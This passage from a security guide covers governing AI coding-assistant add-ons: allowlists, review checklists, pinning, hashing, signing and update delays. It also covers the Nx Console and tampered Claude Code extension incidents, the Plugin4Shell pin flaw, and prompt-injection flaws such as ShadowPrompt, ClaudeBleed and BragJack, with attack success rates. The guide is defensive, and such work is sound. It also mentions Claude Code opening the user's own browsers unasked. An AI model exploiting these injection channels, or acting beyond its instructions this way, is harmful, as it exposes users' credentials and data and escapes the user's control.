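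Claude Code allows all marketplaces if `strictKnownMarketplaces` is missing and blocks them all if the list is empty. The setting approves whole marketplaces, so a single approved marketplace with poor vetting can let in unsafe add-ons. Entries on the allowlist for connectors can give a name, a launch command or an address, and a command or address is safer than a name. Administrators should also turn on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore connectors that users have allowed in their own settings. `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks that users and projects define, including protective ones, so a team that relies on such a hook has to ask an administrator to add it centrally.

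Codex compares both a connector's name and its command or address with the administrator's list. Copilot's check was weaker in late 2025, when GitHub's documentation warned that Copilot compared only a connector's name or ID with the registry. A company that relies on Copilot's "Registry only" setting should find out whether it now checks the command or address too.

**Cursor** is built on VS Code and accepts the same kind of extension list, but it gets its extensions from a different public catalogue, Open VSX. A publisher name that a company trusts in Microsoft's marketplace could belong to someone else on Open VSX.

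Each list applies only to its own product. If a programmer uses VS Code, Claude Code and Codex on one laptop, a connector blocked in Codex may still run in Claude Code. The safest approach is to keep one master list and generate each product's settings from it. Browser extensions need separate policies in the browser.

Skills are the largest gap in the table. Yang and colleagues report that programmers at Transurban, the toll-road company in their study, download skills from public marketplaces, clone repositories that contain them, and copy them from each other's projects. A marketplace setting affects only the marketplace downloads. For a company's own repositories, the source host can require a named reviewer to approve any change to the folders that hold skills, rule files and connector settings. Programmers should open outside repositories on a machine or in a container without company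 credentials until someone has read those folders.

### A review checklist

A reviewer should examine the package that programmers will actually install, because it can differ from the source code the author displays in public.

| Check | What to do | Reasons to refuse or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Find out who they are and whether the company already deals with them | The add-on uses a well-known model's name but comes from someone else |
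| Code and instructions | Read the scripts and the text of every skill, and compare them with the description | It does something the description omits, or part of it is unreadable |
| Hooks | List every command that runs automatically, and open each script it calls | A hook downloads code, or reads credentials it has no use for |
| Network addresses | List every address in the package, then run it on a test machine with a dummy key and watch the traffic | It uses unencrypted connections, sends data to an unexplained address or fetches its instructions at run time |
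| Permissions | Compare what it can reach with what the work requires | It needs far less than it asks for and offers no way to reduce it |
| Who can publish | Find out how many people can release a new version and whether updates install automatically | Nobody can say who controls the publishing account |

Verified-vendor badges, ratings and download counts are not useful signals for deciding which add-ons to allow. JetBrains points out that its verified-vendor badge confirms a publisher's identity but does not guarantee that an extension is safe. Ratings and download counts are easy to fake, and most skills have no feedback at all. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment.

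Powerful abilities alone are also a poor reason to refuse an add-on. In the same study, 85% of readable skills mentioned running commands, using the network, handling credentials or something similar. Koc and colleagues found that SkillSpector's "data exfiltration" warning appeared on slightly more skills that the registry labelled clean than on ones it labelled suspicious. A skill that summarises mail and sends the summary to a chat channel moves data out, but that is its stated job. The reviewer should look for a mismatch between the add-on's description and what it does.

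A test run can miss an attack that the operator triggers later. One of the VS Code assistants could have passed a week-long test, because its operator decided when to collect the 50 files. An add-on that fetches its instructions at run time is even riskier, because its operator can change them after the review without publishing a new version. Snyk's researchers found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content or code that could be changed this way. A company can refuse such a skill or ask the author for a self-contained version.

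Using the checklist, the company might make these decisions about the billing programmer's add-ons. It approves one version of the formatter if the publisher is well known and the test run shows no unexplained traffic. It moves the team's plugin to the private marketplace after someone reads the start-up hook. It approves the error-log connector on the condition that someone keeps checking the logs for tokens. It holds off on approving the mail connector until the connector's operator can limit it to the alerts folder.

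The reviewer should record the version, the date, the reasons and the name of someone who needs the add-on. When that person leaves or stops using it, the company can withdraw the approval.

### Whether strict lists drive programmers to unapproved tools

The usual objection to allowlists is that programmers will work around them. If approval takes three weeks, some will install add-ons on personal laptops instead, and the company will know less about which add-ons they use than it did before the allowlist.

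Strict approval lists could plausibly push employees to use unapproved tools, but the evidence for this is thin. Reco found that 80% of employees' AI tools were ungoverned, which shows that people do use unapproved tools. But many of those employers may have had no list at all, so the finding doesn't show that strict lists were the cause.

When programmers can install any extension, they can add a hostile one by accident in a few seconds, but getting around an allowlist on a managed machine means deliberately moving company code to a personal machine or account. Fewer people will do that, and the company can explicitly forbid it. Some will still do it, and they may be the ones with the most urgent work.

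The best response is to make getting approval faster than working around it. A company can approve a useful set of add-ons before it starts enforcing the list, using the inventory to see what programmers already rely on. It can promise a first answer within a day or two and name an approved alternative whenever it refuses something. It can also provide a test machine with no company credentials, where programmers may try any add-on. A private marketplace also helps, because installing a colleague's skill from it is easier than copying files between repositories.

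To check whether its list is driving employees to unapproved tools, a company should record how long requests wait and repeat the inventory, including personal accounts and OAuth grants, a month after the list takes effect. If the number of unapproved tools has increased, it should look first at the requests that waited longest.

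## Controlling updates to approved add-ons

A reviewer approves the code in one version of an add-on. When the publisher releases another version, the new code keeps the old version's place on the allowlist and its access to the programmer's laptop, even though nobody at the company has read it. Updates may also install automatically. For example, GitHub's *CLI plugin reference* explains that Copilot's command-line assistant updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted directory.

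Suppose the company approved version 4.2 of the billing programmer's formatter in March, and the editor installs 4.3 in April. If an attacker took over the publisher's account in between, the March review offers no protection. Someone could also replace the file without changing the version number. An approval should therefore apply to particular contents, identified by a hash, and end when those contents change.

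In 2026 attackers used both routes, and researchers found that four assistants did not properly enforce the usual defence.

### Nx Console and the breach of GitHub

Nx Console, the editor extension behind the GitHub breach, has over 2.2 million installs. On 18 May 2026, an attacker published a hostile version, 18.95.0, using a genuine contributor's access. Hsu, in *Postmortem*, the Nx team's own account, traces the attack back a week (all times are UTC):

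- **11 May, 20:43.** The contributor, working on a project outside Nx, installed a code library that attackers had poisoned 77 minutes earlier. Malware in the library stole the login token for GitHub's command-line tool and began using it within 74 seconds.
- **11 to 16 May.** The attacker used the token in Nx's repositories. GitHub's audit log recorded this activity, but nobody at Nx was monitoring the log.
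- **18 May, 12:30.** The attacker uploaded the hostile version to Microsoft's marketplace, where it passed signing checks and a basic malware scan. It went live on Open VSX, the catalogue that Cursor uses, three minutes later.
- **12:36.** A maintainer received the routine email that Microsoft sends after every upload. They were not expecting a release.
- **12:47.** The maintainer removed the version from Microsoft's marketplace. It stayed on Open VSX, which sends no such emails, until 13:09.

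According to Nx's timeline, the release was live on Microsoft's marketplace for about 17 minutes from the upload, and on Open VSX for 36 minutes. Nx's summary gives about 11 minutes for Microsoft's marketplace because it counts from the email.

Any core contributor could publish Nx Console without a second person's approval, although Nx already required this approval for some of its other software. Nx has since extended the requirement to Nx Console.

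The hostile version probably ran on well over 28 machines, but the exact number is unclear. Microsoft recorded 28 installs. That figure may leave out automatic updates, though Nx had not been able to confirm this. Open VSX recorded 41 downloads from 21 network addresses. Nx's telemetry counted about 6,000 activations, but an activation is one start of the extension, so a single machine can produce several.

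Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, found that the extension's hostile code ran within seconds of a programmer opening a project. It searched for Claude Code's settings and for credentials for GitHub, cloud services and the 1Password password manager. Kurmi's analysis, first published the same day, said that Open VSX was not affected. Nx later found that it was, so the early report would have wrongly reassured any Cursor user who relied on it.

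One of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company detected the compromise on 18 May and that its findings so far are consistent with the attacker's claim to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories. GitHub did not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0. A group called TeamPCP offered the code for sale at a starting price of $50,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026).

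GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' repositories, though some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. As a precaution, it replaced the key it uses to sign its Enterprise Server software.

A company could have reviewed Nx Console carefully in April and still received the malicious version in May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends turning off automatic updates for editor extensions in high-security environments and enforcing an allowlist.

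### The tampered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

In October 2026, an attacker tampered with the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that Cursor served to its users, without breaking into Anthropic.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how an attacker used a series of stolen credentials to gain write access to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The first was an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy agent traces from a shared storage area. A few traces contained unredacted credentials. Starting with those, the attacker reached several online tools that Cursor's staff used and found more credentials there, including the one that allowed writing files to the cache.

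The stolen traces were mostly from 2025. Some of the credentials in them presumably still worked months later, since the attacker used them to gain further access.

On 29 October, the attacker placed altered copies of the Claude Code extension in that cache. Cursor served them to at most 5,000 users for about 11 hours, from roughly 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Open VSX had only the genuine version throughout. Apparently nothing compared the cached file with the original before sending it to users, or the mismatch would have been found sooner.

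A user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the attacker's code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without the user clicking anything, and that the rest of the file looked like the standard extension. The added code tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the machine. According to Cursor's *Security notice — malicious version of Anthropic.claude-code (2.1.313)*, this failed on most Macs and Windows machines because the login service needs administrator rights to start. Hall also found programming mistakes that would have stopped it, though the next attacker may well avoid them.

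Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313, but the November update also lists 2.1.312. A company that blocked only 2.1.313 on the first day could have left the other tampered version in use. When a marketplace itself is compromised, it is safer to stop all updates from it until investigators know which files changed.

### Plugin4Shell: four assistants that did not check their pins

A plugin marketplace is often a catalogue file that lists the addresses of the plugins' repositories. To stop a plugin from changing after review, the catalogue can pin it to one commit, a saved state of the repository's files. Git, the version-control program, identifies each commit by a 40-character hash.

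*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not reliably enforce these pins. Each assistant asked git for the pinned commit but did not check that git had returned it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make git return different code, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* describes the fix as a single line that compares the code received with the pin and stops if they differ.

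The attacker must control the plugin's repository. This limitation offers little reassurance, because a pin is meant to protect against a hostile or compromised publisher. AIR also reports that attackers hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over the repositories behind them.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's findings with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. This was the position when it published on 6 October:

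| Assistant | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry that adds the check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it is retiring the product |

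Companies should require at least the patched versions of Claude Code and Codex. They cannot count on a vulnerability scanner to find older copies, because most scanners match software against the public list of numbered flaws known as CVEs, and Plugin4Shell had no CVE number as of 18 September.

In October, GitHub's reference page for Copilot still described pinned installs as unaffected by branch moves, a guarantee that AIR says fails. An administrator should look for a newer release that adds the check. Until there is one, the company can keep the plugin's files in its own marketplace, because Copilot's catalogue format lets an entry point to a folder in the marketplace's repository instead of an outside address. The plugin's author then has no control over the repository that Copilot downloads from. In May, GitHub (2026) began a public preview that lets a company define its marketplaces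 centrally for everyone using Copilot's command-line assistant.

Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. A company making the same move should test pinning in Antigravity CLI before relying on it.

AIR argues that no marketplace can fully fix Plugin4Shell, because the error is in the assistant. This is true of marketplaces that only point to other people's repositories. But AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace were unaffected, so it seems to allow for exceptions.

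### What pinning, hash checks, signing and delays guarantee

These controls are easy to confuse because vendors often describe all of them as ways to make sure that an add-on is "authentic".

| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The product asks for the reviewed version and does not move to a newer one | Whether the product receives what it asked for |
| Hash check | The file received is identical to the file reviewed | Whether the reviewed file was safe, and anything it downloads later |
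| Signing | Someone with access to a particular signing key approved this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether that person was the real publisher, and whether the file is safe |
| Delayed updates | Other people had some time to notice a problem before the company installed the file | Whether anybody did notice |

**Pinning** would have kept Nx Console at its previous version during the attack, but it works only if the product enforces it, and support varies. Xebia's *Where GitHub Copilot extension points break governance* found in mid-2026 that Copilot's plugin command installed whatever the source contained at the time, and users could not choose a version. Soon afterwards, NewReleases' *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* listed pinning to an exact commit as a new feature. For editor extensions, the version entries in VS Code's allowlist can serve as pins.

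Pinning an add-on by version number alone gives weak protection. A machine pinned to version 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension could have received the tampered file from Cursor's cache, because that file had the same version number.

**A hash check** closes this gap. The company records a hash of the package it reviewed, and its tools compare that with the hash of any copy they are about to install. Changing even one character of the package produces a different hash. If the company had recorded the hash of the genuine extension from Open VSX, the tampered copy would have failed the comparison, assuming that Cursor normally passes files on unchanged.

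The hash check covers only the package, not any code the package downloads later. The code added to Nx Console was under 3 kilobytes and mainly fetched a much larger program from a hidden commit in Nx's official repository. If a reviewer had approved an extension like that, its hash would still match even though the extension downloads malware. This is another reason to refuse add-ons that fetch code at run time.

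**Signing** uses a private key to mark a file so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed. Signing works with automatic updates because the publisher can sign each new version, whereas a hash has to be recorded again each time. But signing fails when an attacker has the publisher's access, which is how the hostile version of Nx Console passed Microsoft's signing checks. The poisoned library that started the attack also had valid provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package, because the attackers had taken over the real pipeline.

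Signing would have been more useful against the attack on Cursor, where the attacker could write to the marketplace's cache but did not have Anthropic's access. If Anthropic had signed the extension and the editor had checked for Anthropic's signature, the altered copy would have failed the check. A signature added by the marketplace would have protected users less, because someone who can write to a marketplace's storage may also be able to get files signed.

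Signing keys also need replacing when someone may have stolen them. After GitHub replaced its Enterprise Server key, customers had to install the new public key before they could upgrade, and anyone who didn't would have missed later security fixes. This was inconvenient, but continuing to accept updates signed with the old key would have been worse.

These controls do little to secure a remote connector, because the company never receives a file to check. The company can record the list of tools the connector offers and require a new approval when the list changes, but it has no equivalent check on what the operator does with the data.

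### How long to wait

Delaying updates takes the least work of these controls because nobody has to review the code. The company installs a release only after it has been public for a set time. The three hostile releases described above and the JetBrains extensions that stole API keys give a rough idea of how long to wait.

| Hostile release | Time available | One-hour wait | 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
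| Nx Console on Microsoft's marketplace | About 17 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Nx Console on Open VSX | About 36 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Does not avoid it | Avoids it, if the wait starts when the company first sees the file |
| JetBrains extensions | Over seven months for the earliest | Does not avoid them | Does not avoid them |

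A one-hour wait would also have been too short to protect the Nx contributor whose token the attackers stole, because the poisoned library was already 77 minutes old. This contradicts Hsu's claim that any non-zero waiting period would have blocked it. A 24-hour wait would have been enough, because a public warning appeared less than five hours after the release.

The condition in the table's third row matters because many delay settings count from the date the publisher released a version. The attacker in the Cursor case replaced cached copies of particular versions. If the genuine version had already been out for two days, a 24-hour delay based on its release date would have let the tampered copy through immediately. The company should start the delay when it first sees the file's hash.

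For the formatter, the update could go like this:

1. An automated job finds version 4.3, downloads it to a machine with no company credentials, and records the time and the hash. It does not install it anywhere.
2. After 24 hours, the job downloads 4.3 again. If the file has disappeared or its hash has changed, the job stops and alerts someone.
3. A reviewer compares 4.3 with 4.2, looking mainly for new downloads, commands and network addresses, and repeats the test run.
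4. An administrator adds the new version and its hash to the approved list. Only then do programmers' laptops receive it.

Step 2 is easy to leave out, but the one-day wait helps only if somebody checks what happened during it. If the publisher withdraws a hostile version after the company has downloaded it, the company will still have its copy.

A delay can help even if every company waits 24 hours, because malicious updates can be discovered before anyone installs them. In the Nx case, the maintainers removed the release because of an email about the upload, which would have arrived even if nobody had installed it. A user also reported the strange install, but the maintainers saw that report only after they had removed the release. Security companies can also examine new releases without being victims of them. Some attacks may still come to light only after someone is harmed, and those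 would take 24 hours longer to discover if every company waited.

A better objection is that an attacker can wait too. Hostile code that does nothing for its first week would pass a 24-hour delay, and a seven-day delay as well if nobody reads the code. The short times in the table come from attacks that people caught quickly, and others may remain undetected. A delay is worth having because it takes little effort and would have protected users from some serious attacks, but it can't replace the review.

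For most companies, 24 hours is a sensible minimum delay before installing add-on updates. A week is reasonable for an add-on with wide access and a small publisher, because it gives people more time to find problems. Beyond a week, the risk from missing security fixes probably grows faster than the benefit of waiting.

### Making an exception for urgent fixes

Every delay also holds back fixes for flaws that attackers may already know about. In June 2026, STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) listed a flaw in Copilot Chat that could disclose information. It was rated 8.4 out of 10 for severity and had an official fix. Forkast describes four more Copilot-related flaws that Microsoft addressed in July. One could let an attacker run code through the Copilot plugin for JetBrains editors, and the fix was to update the plugin. A company that had pinned the old version and forgotten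 about it would have stayed vulnerable indefinitely.

The Canadian alert recommends turning off automatic updates for editor extensions in sensitive environments, but it also lists patching applications among its priorities. Both pieces of advice are sound if someone at the company takes over updating the extensions.

Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is a better reason to skip the wait than severity alone, because vendors publish severe flaws all the time. eSecurity Planet's *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits* (2026) describes how CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded to a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. Because attackers were exploiting it, CISA gave federal agencies until 28 September to fix it and told them to look for signs of a break-in. SharePoint is not an add-on, but a company can apply the same test to add-on updates. By that test, the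 fix for the Copilot Chat flaw could have waited 24 hours, since STAR Labs recorded no known exploitation and rated exploitation as less likely.

An exception should shorten the wait and leave the other checks in place. Attackers can call a hostile release an urgent security fix, and a company that installs anything with that label has given them a way around the delay. Before approving an early update, a named person should:

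- confirm the flaw through a source outside the marketplace, such as the vendor's own security page or a government alert;
- check that the package's hash or signature matches what the vendor publishes, if the vendor publishes one;
- run the new version on a test machine, even if only for an hour;
- record the reason, and arrange the full review for the next working day.

Switching the add-on off until the wait is over is often simpler, and it avoids both the old flaw and the risk of a hostile update. The billing programmer can format code by hand for a day. Switching off the coding assistant itself would be much more disruptive, so the company will need the exception mainly for the assistant and a few add-ons that people can't work without.

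Going back to an older version that the company has already reviewed should not require a wait. The Canadian alert, for example, suggested returning to Nx Console 18.94.0. If the company's delay on updates also blocks rollbacks, a hostile version may stay installed.

Vendors do not announce every security fix, so some fixes will never qualify as urgent. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in Claude Code three months before AIR published the flaw, but the release notes covered dropped connections, scrolling and loading speed, not the flaw. A company that updates only when it reads about a security problem would have seen no reason to install that version. Ordinary updates therefore need a deadline as well as a delay. For example, a company could require a reviewer to approve or reject each new version of an add-on within two weeks.

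### Testing that the controls are in force

The project in which the Nx contributor installed the poisoned library had a setting to guard against this kind of attack. It was supposed to stop pnpm, a program that downloads JavaScript libraries, from installing any version less than seven days old, but pnpm installed the library when it was only 77 minutes old.

The setting works only in pnpm 10.16 and later. The project had pinned pnpm to version 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning or an error. Anyone who read the settings file would have concluded that the delay was active. Hsu considers this the gap that mattered most for the theft of the token. It also shows a drawback of pinning, since the project had locked itself to a version that lacked the protection it wanted.

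According to GitHub's reference page, Copilot's command-line assistant also ignores a marketplace's automatic-update setting in a repository's files, although it accepts the setting. This is sensible because a downloaded repository should not be able to turn on updates. But a team that tries to manage updates from its repository will have a setting that appears correct but has no effect.

The only reliable way to find out whether the control works is to try something it should block. A company can do this safely with a harmless test add-on that it publishes itself, on a test machine with the same settings as a programmer's laptop.

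A tester can check the delay by publishing a new version and trying to install it straight away. The installation should fail with a message about the version's age. The tester should then be able to install a version older than the waiting period. Without this second attempt, a broken network connection could look like a working delay.

To check that version pinning works, you can pin the test add-on to one version, publish a newer one, and restart the editor or assistant several times over a day or two. The installed version should stay the same.

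To test the hash check, a tester can change one word in a comment inside the stored package, keep the version number the same, and try to install it. The product should refuse. If it installs the package, it is checking only the version number. For plugins that come from a repository, someone should also compare the installed files with the reviewed copy, because the assistants affected by Plugin4Shell reported success even though they had the wrong code.

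An organization can test its exception for urgent updates by approving one for the test add-on and measuring how long it takes to reach every machine. Laptops that are switched off or rarely connect will take longest, and it is better to know the delay before an attack.

An administrator should repeat these tests in each product the company uses, because a setting that works in VS Code may not work in Cursor or Copilot. They should also repeat them after updating the editor, the assistant or the package manager. As a further safeguard, Hsu recommends making the build fail if pnpm is older than version 10.16. If another protection depends on a minimum version of a program, the company can likewise block older versions in its pipelines and on its laptops, so that a missing protection causes an obvious error.

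## Restricting browser extensions

Browser extensions update automatically too. Durnas explains in *Why browser extensions are a major security risk* that Chrome asks the user again only when a new version needs more permissions. An extension that received access to every site at installation can therefore become malicious without another prompt. In late 2024, an attacker phished a developer's account at the security company Cyberhaven and released a malicious update to the company's Chrome extension, which nobody caught for 24 hours. A reviewer should judge a browser extension by what a malicious version could do with the same permissions.

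### What each permission exposes

Every extension has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it requests. Chrome warns the user about the more serious permissions, and once the user accepts, the extension keeps them until someone removes them. Edge and other browsers built on the same code work similarly.

Suppose the billing programmer is signed in to the source code host, the cloud console, mail and the log viewer, all open in one browser.

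| Permission | What it allows | What it exposes in this browser |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | Reading and changing pages on the listed sites | Whichever of the four sites are on the list, or all of them if the extension has "all sites" |
| Scripts run inside pages | Reading what a page displays and what the user types; clicking buttons | Private code, password-reset links, tokens in log lines, cloud settings |
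| Cookies | Reading the cookies that keep the user signed in | Sessions that an attacker can copy to another computer |
| Debugging interface (`debugger`) | Controlling a tab and reading its traffic after decryption | Everything the page sends or receives, and any action the programmer could take there |
| Messages to programs on the computer (`nativeMessaging`) | Exchanging messages with a program that has registered with the browser | Whatever that program will open or run on request |

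An extension can run scripts and use the cookie permission only on sites it has access to. To read the source host's cookies, for example, it needs both the cookie permission and access to that host. The debugging interface is an exception, because Chrome treats it as access to every site.

Browsers normally keep sites apart, so that a page on one site can't read the programmer's mail on another, but an extension with access to both sites bypasses this separation. If the extension copies a session cookie, an attacker can keep using the account after the programmer closes the laptop.

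A browser extension can send messages only to local programs that have registered to receive them, which limits the risk. Password managers and Claude Code's link to Chrome both work this way. The remaining risk depends on what the program does with a message.

Security software on the laptop may not notice a hostile extension because, as Durnas points out, the extension's requests come from the browser and look like ordinary browsing.

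### Extensions that read pages and AI chats

An extension can do serious harm just by reading data. In 2026, Microsoft described extensions that posed as AI assistants and recorded nearly every web address their users visited, along with excerpts of their chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The recorded data included addresses of internal sites, and such addresses can reveal project names, customer numbers and occasionally a token. Users could turn the collection off, but the next update turned it back on.

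The extensions reportedly had about 900,000 installs, and Microsoft's telemetry showed activity in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants (organisations' accounts with Microsoft). One affected laptop is presumably enough for a tenant to be counted, so the tenant count measures how widely the extensions spread, not how much any one company lost.

Microsoft also saw browsers with built-in AI agents download these extensions without the user's explicit approval. A company therefore needs a technical block as well as a rule telling employees what they may install.

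Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 18 high-risk AI extensions to Google, which removed some and warned the owners of others. Eighteen chosen examples say nothing about how common such extensions are, but several would have been dangerous in the billing programmer's browser:

- Supersonic AI, a mail assistant, sent the contents of displayed emails to an outside server. In Unit 42's test, these included a one-time login code.
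- A translation extension worked as described but also asked to monitor web requests and control the browser's proxy settings. It downloaded its routing rules at start-up, so the publisher could redirect traffic without releasing a new version.
- An extension called Chrome MCP Server promised "100% local processing". It connected to an outside server that could send it more than 30 commands, including one to run code in pages where the user was signed in.

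Another of the 18, a job-application assistant, forwarded users' OpenAI, Gemini and Claude keys to its developer's server. Unit 42 classifies it as an infostealer. The behaviour could also result from careless design, but the developer receives the keys either way.

An extension that asks for few permissions can still be risky. The security company LayerX showed that an extension without special permissions could reach prompts in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. A prompt is text on a page, so an extension that can run a script on that page can usually read it. Programmers paste code, error messages and sometimes keys into these prompts.

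### Assistants that drive the browser

Claude in Chrome, the Anthropic extension that connects Claude Code to a signed-in browser, reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *How to Use Claude's Chrome Extension and Browser Agent* reports that it requests 16 permissions, including access to the debugging interface, which it uses to click and type. A reviewer would normally refuse an extension that requested such broad access, but this one needs it to work, so the risk has to be limited by restricting which sites and accounts the extension can reach.

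Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes manual and automatic modes much like Claude Code's. Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork assistant. In a third mode, Claude acts without approval prompts or automatic checks.

The guide also bans some actions in every mode, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions. It bans following instructions found in emails or web pages, but that ban works only when the model or a safeguard recognises the instruction. Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about entering sensitive data. The permissions guide requires the user's consent, while *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists it as prohibited. A company that relies on this limit should test it.

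Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in and adds them to the conversation, so Anthropic receives any customer names shown on the billing dashboard. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension for "work accounts with sensitive company data" and recommends a separate browser profile. The billing programmer currently uses the assistant in their everyday browser, which goes against this advice. However, Anthropic turns the extension on by default for most companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, so their administrators have to turn it off to block it.

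Other companies build the assistant into the browser. Google has put Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft has an assistant in Edge, and OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon are browsers designed around an assistant. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's sessions. This mode is sensible for reading public documentation, but it doesn't work for an internal dashboard that requires a login.

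Agentic browsers weaken the separation between sites. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each tool the agent can use, such as fetching a page or reading browsing history, lets data move between areas that should stay separate. A hostile page can't read the programmer's mail directly, but an agent that reads both might copy text from one to the other.

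A coding assistant may still reach the browser when its extension is blocked. Anthropic's desktop app has its own browser, which needs no extension and which a separate setting controls. Claude Code can also start programs, including browsers. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, asked to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, opened the page in Willison's regular Firefox and later used Safari, though Willison had not told it to use browser automation. Keeping an assistant out of the everyday browser altogether requires running it in a sandbox or on a separate machine.

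### How often hidden instructions succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection in browsers have fallen sharply. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that 23.6% of attacks in 123 test cases succeeded against its browser agent without mitigations, according to Willison (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives much lower rates on a different test. Anthropic built 110 web environments, each containing an attack the model was certain to encounter, and made 10 attempts in each.

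| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with a success, without safeguards | Successful attempts in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% (one attempt) |

The last column is closest to what users get, because Cowork always runs at least some of the safeguards. It shows zero successes in 110 environments, but even if those environments were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

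Testers developed these attacks, which were not a random sample, against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then replayed them against newer models. An attacker who could practise on the current model would probably do better. In Anthropic's coding tests, where the attacker trains on the test scenarios, attack success rates were much higher.

The model's name can also be misleading, because an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1 when certain safety classifiers flag a request. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 occurred in sessions that had switched this way. Programmers who work on security problems may trigger the switch more often than most users.

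Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the model's system card has a separate section on prompt injection. A company choosing that model should use the newer figures.

None of these rates applies to other companies' products. In June 2026, LayerX tricked AI browsers including Atlas and Comet into bypassing their guardrails (Mascellino, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's results justify using automatic mode rather than skipping approvals, but not giving the assistant a browser that is signed in to the cloud console.

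### Flaws that let other extensions or pages give commands

Some attacks don't need to persuade the model that a web page is worth obeying, because they send commands through a channel it trusts.

In March 2026, Koi reported that Claude's browser extension accepted commands from every subdomain of Anthropic's claude.ai, including one that hosted another company's CAPTCHA code. An old copy of that code was vulnerable, so any website could have used it to send Claude a prompt. The extension should have accepted commands only from the exact addresses that needed to send them. Anthropic fixed the flaw, called ShadowPrompt, in version 1.0.41.

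LayerX disclosed a related flaw, ClaudeBleed, in May. The extension checked which page a command came from but not who had put the script on that page, so another extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could give Claude commands. SecurityWeek reported that the first fix did not remove the cause. Anthropic also limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, but in July Manifold Security found that another extension could still start tasks involving Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, according to The Hacker News (2026).

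At the time, a user in the default mode still had to approve the forged task. The newer side panel defaults to automatic mode, in which software reviews most actions instead. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) treats both flaws as patched. Manifold found its gap after Anthropic's fix, so a company should ask Anthropic which version closed that gap.

In the broadest demonstration, in September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that one extension, BragJack, could take over the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Trent (2026) explains in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the extension altered network traffic so that the assistant received the attacker's instructions as its own prompt. This was possible because the assistants were not isolated from ordinary extensions, which are far less powerful. BragJack needed only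 the permissions that people usually give an ad blocker, as Loupia reported in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (2026).

The BragJack demonstrations included reading local files, taking screenshots and sending out summaries of a user's mail, though The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) notes that only some of them reached files, sensors or browser data. BragJack was a proof of concept, and the extension had to be installed already. Google and Microsoft have released patches. The other vendors paid bounties, which doesn't show that they fixed the problem.

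Because of these flaws, a company reviewing an ad blocker should consider the assistant's permissions as well as the ad blocker's own, since an ad blocker installed in the same browser as an assistant may be able to misuse both. The safest browser profile for an assistant has no other extensions.

### Comparing the controls

Borah argues that patches fix bugs but leave the assistant with the same authority. The controls below differ mainly in how much of that authority they remove.

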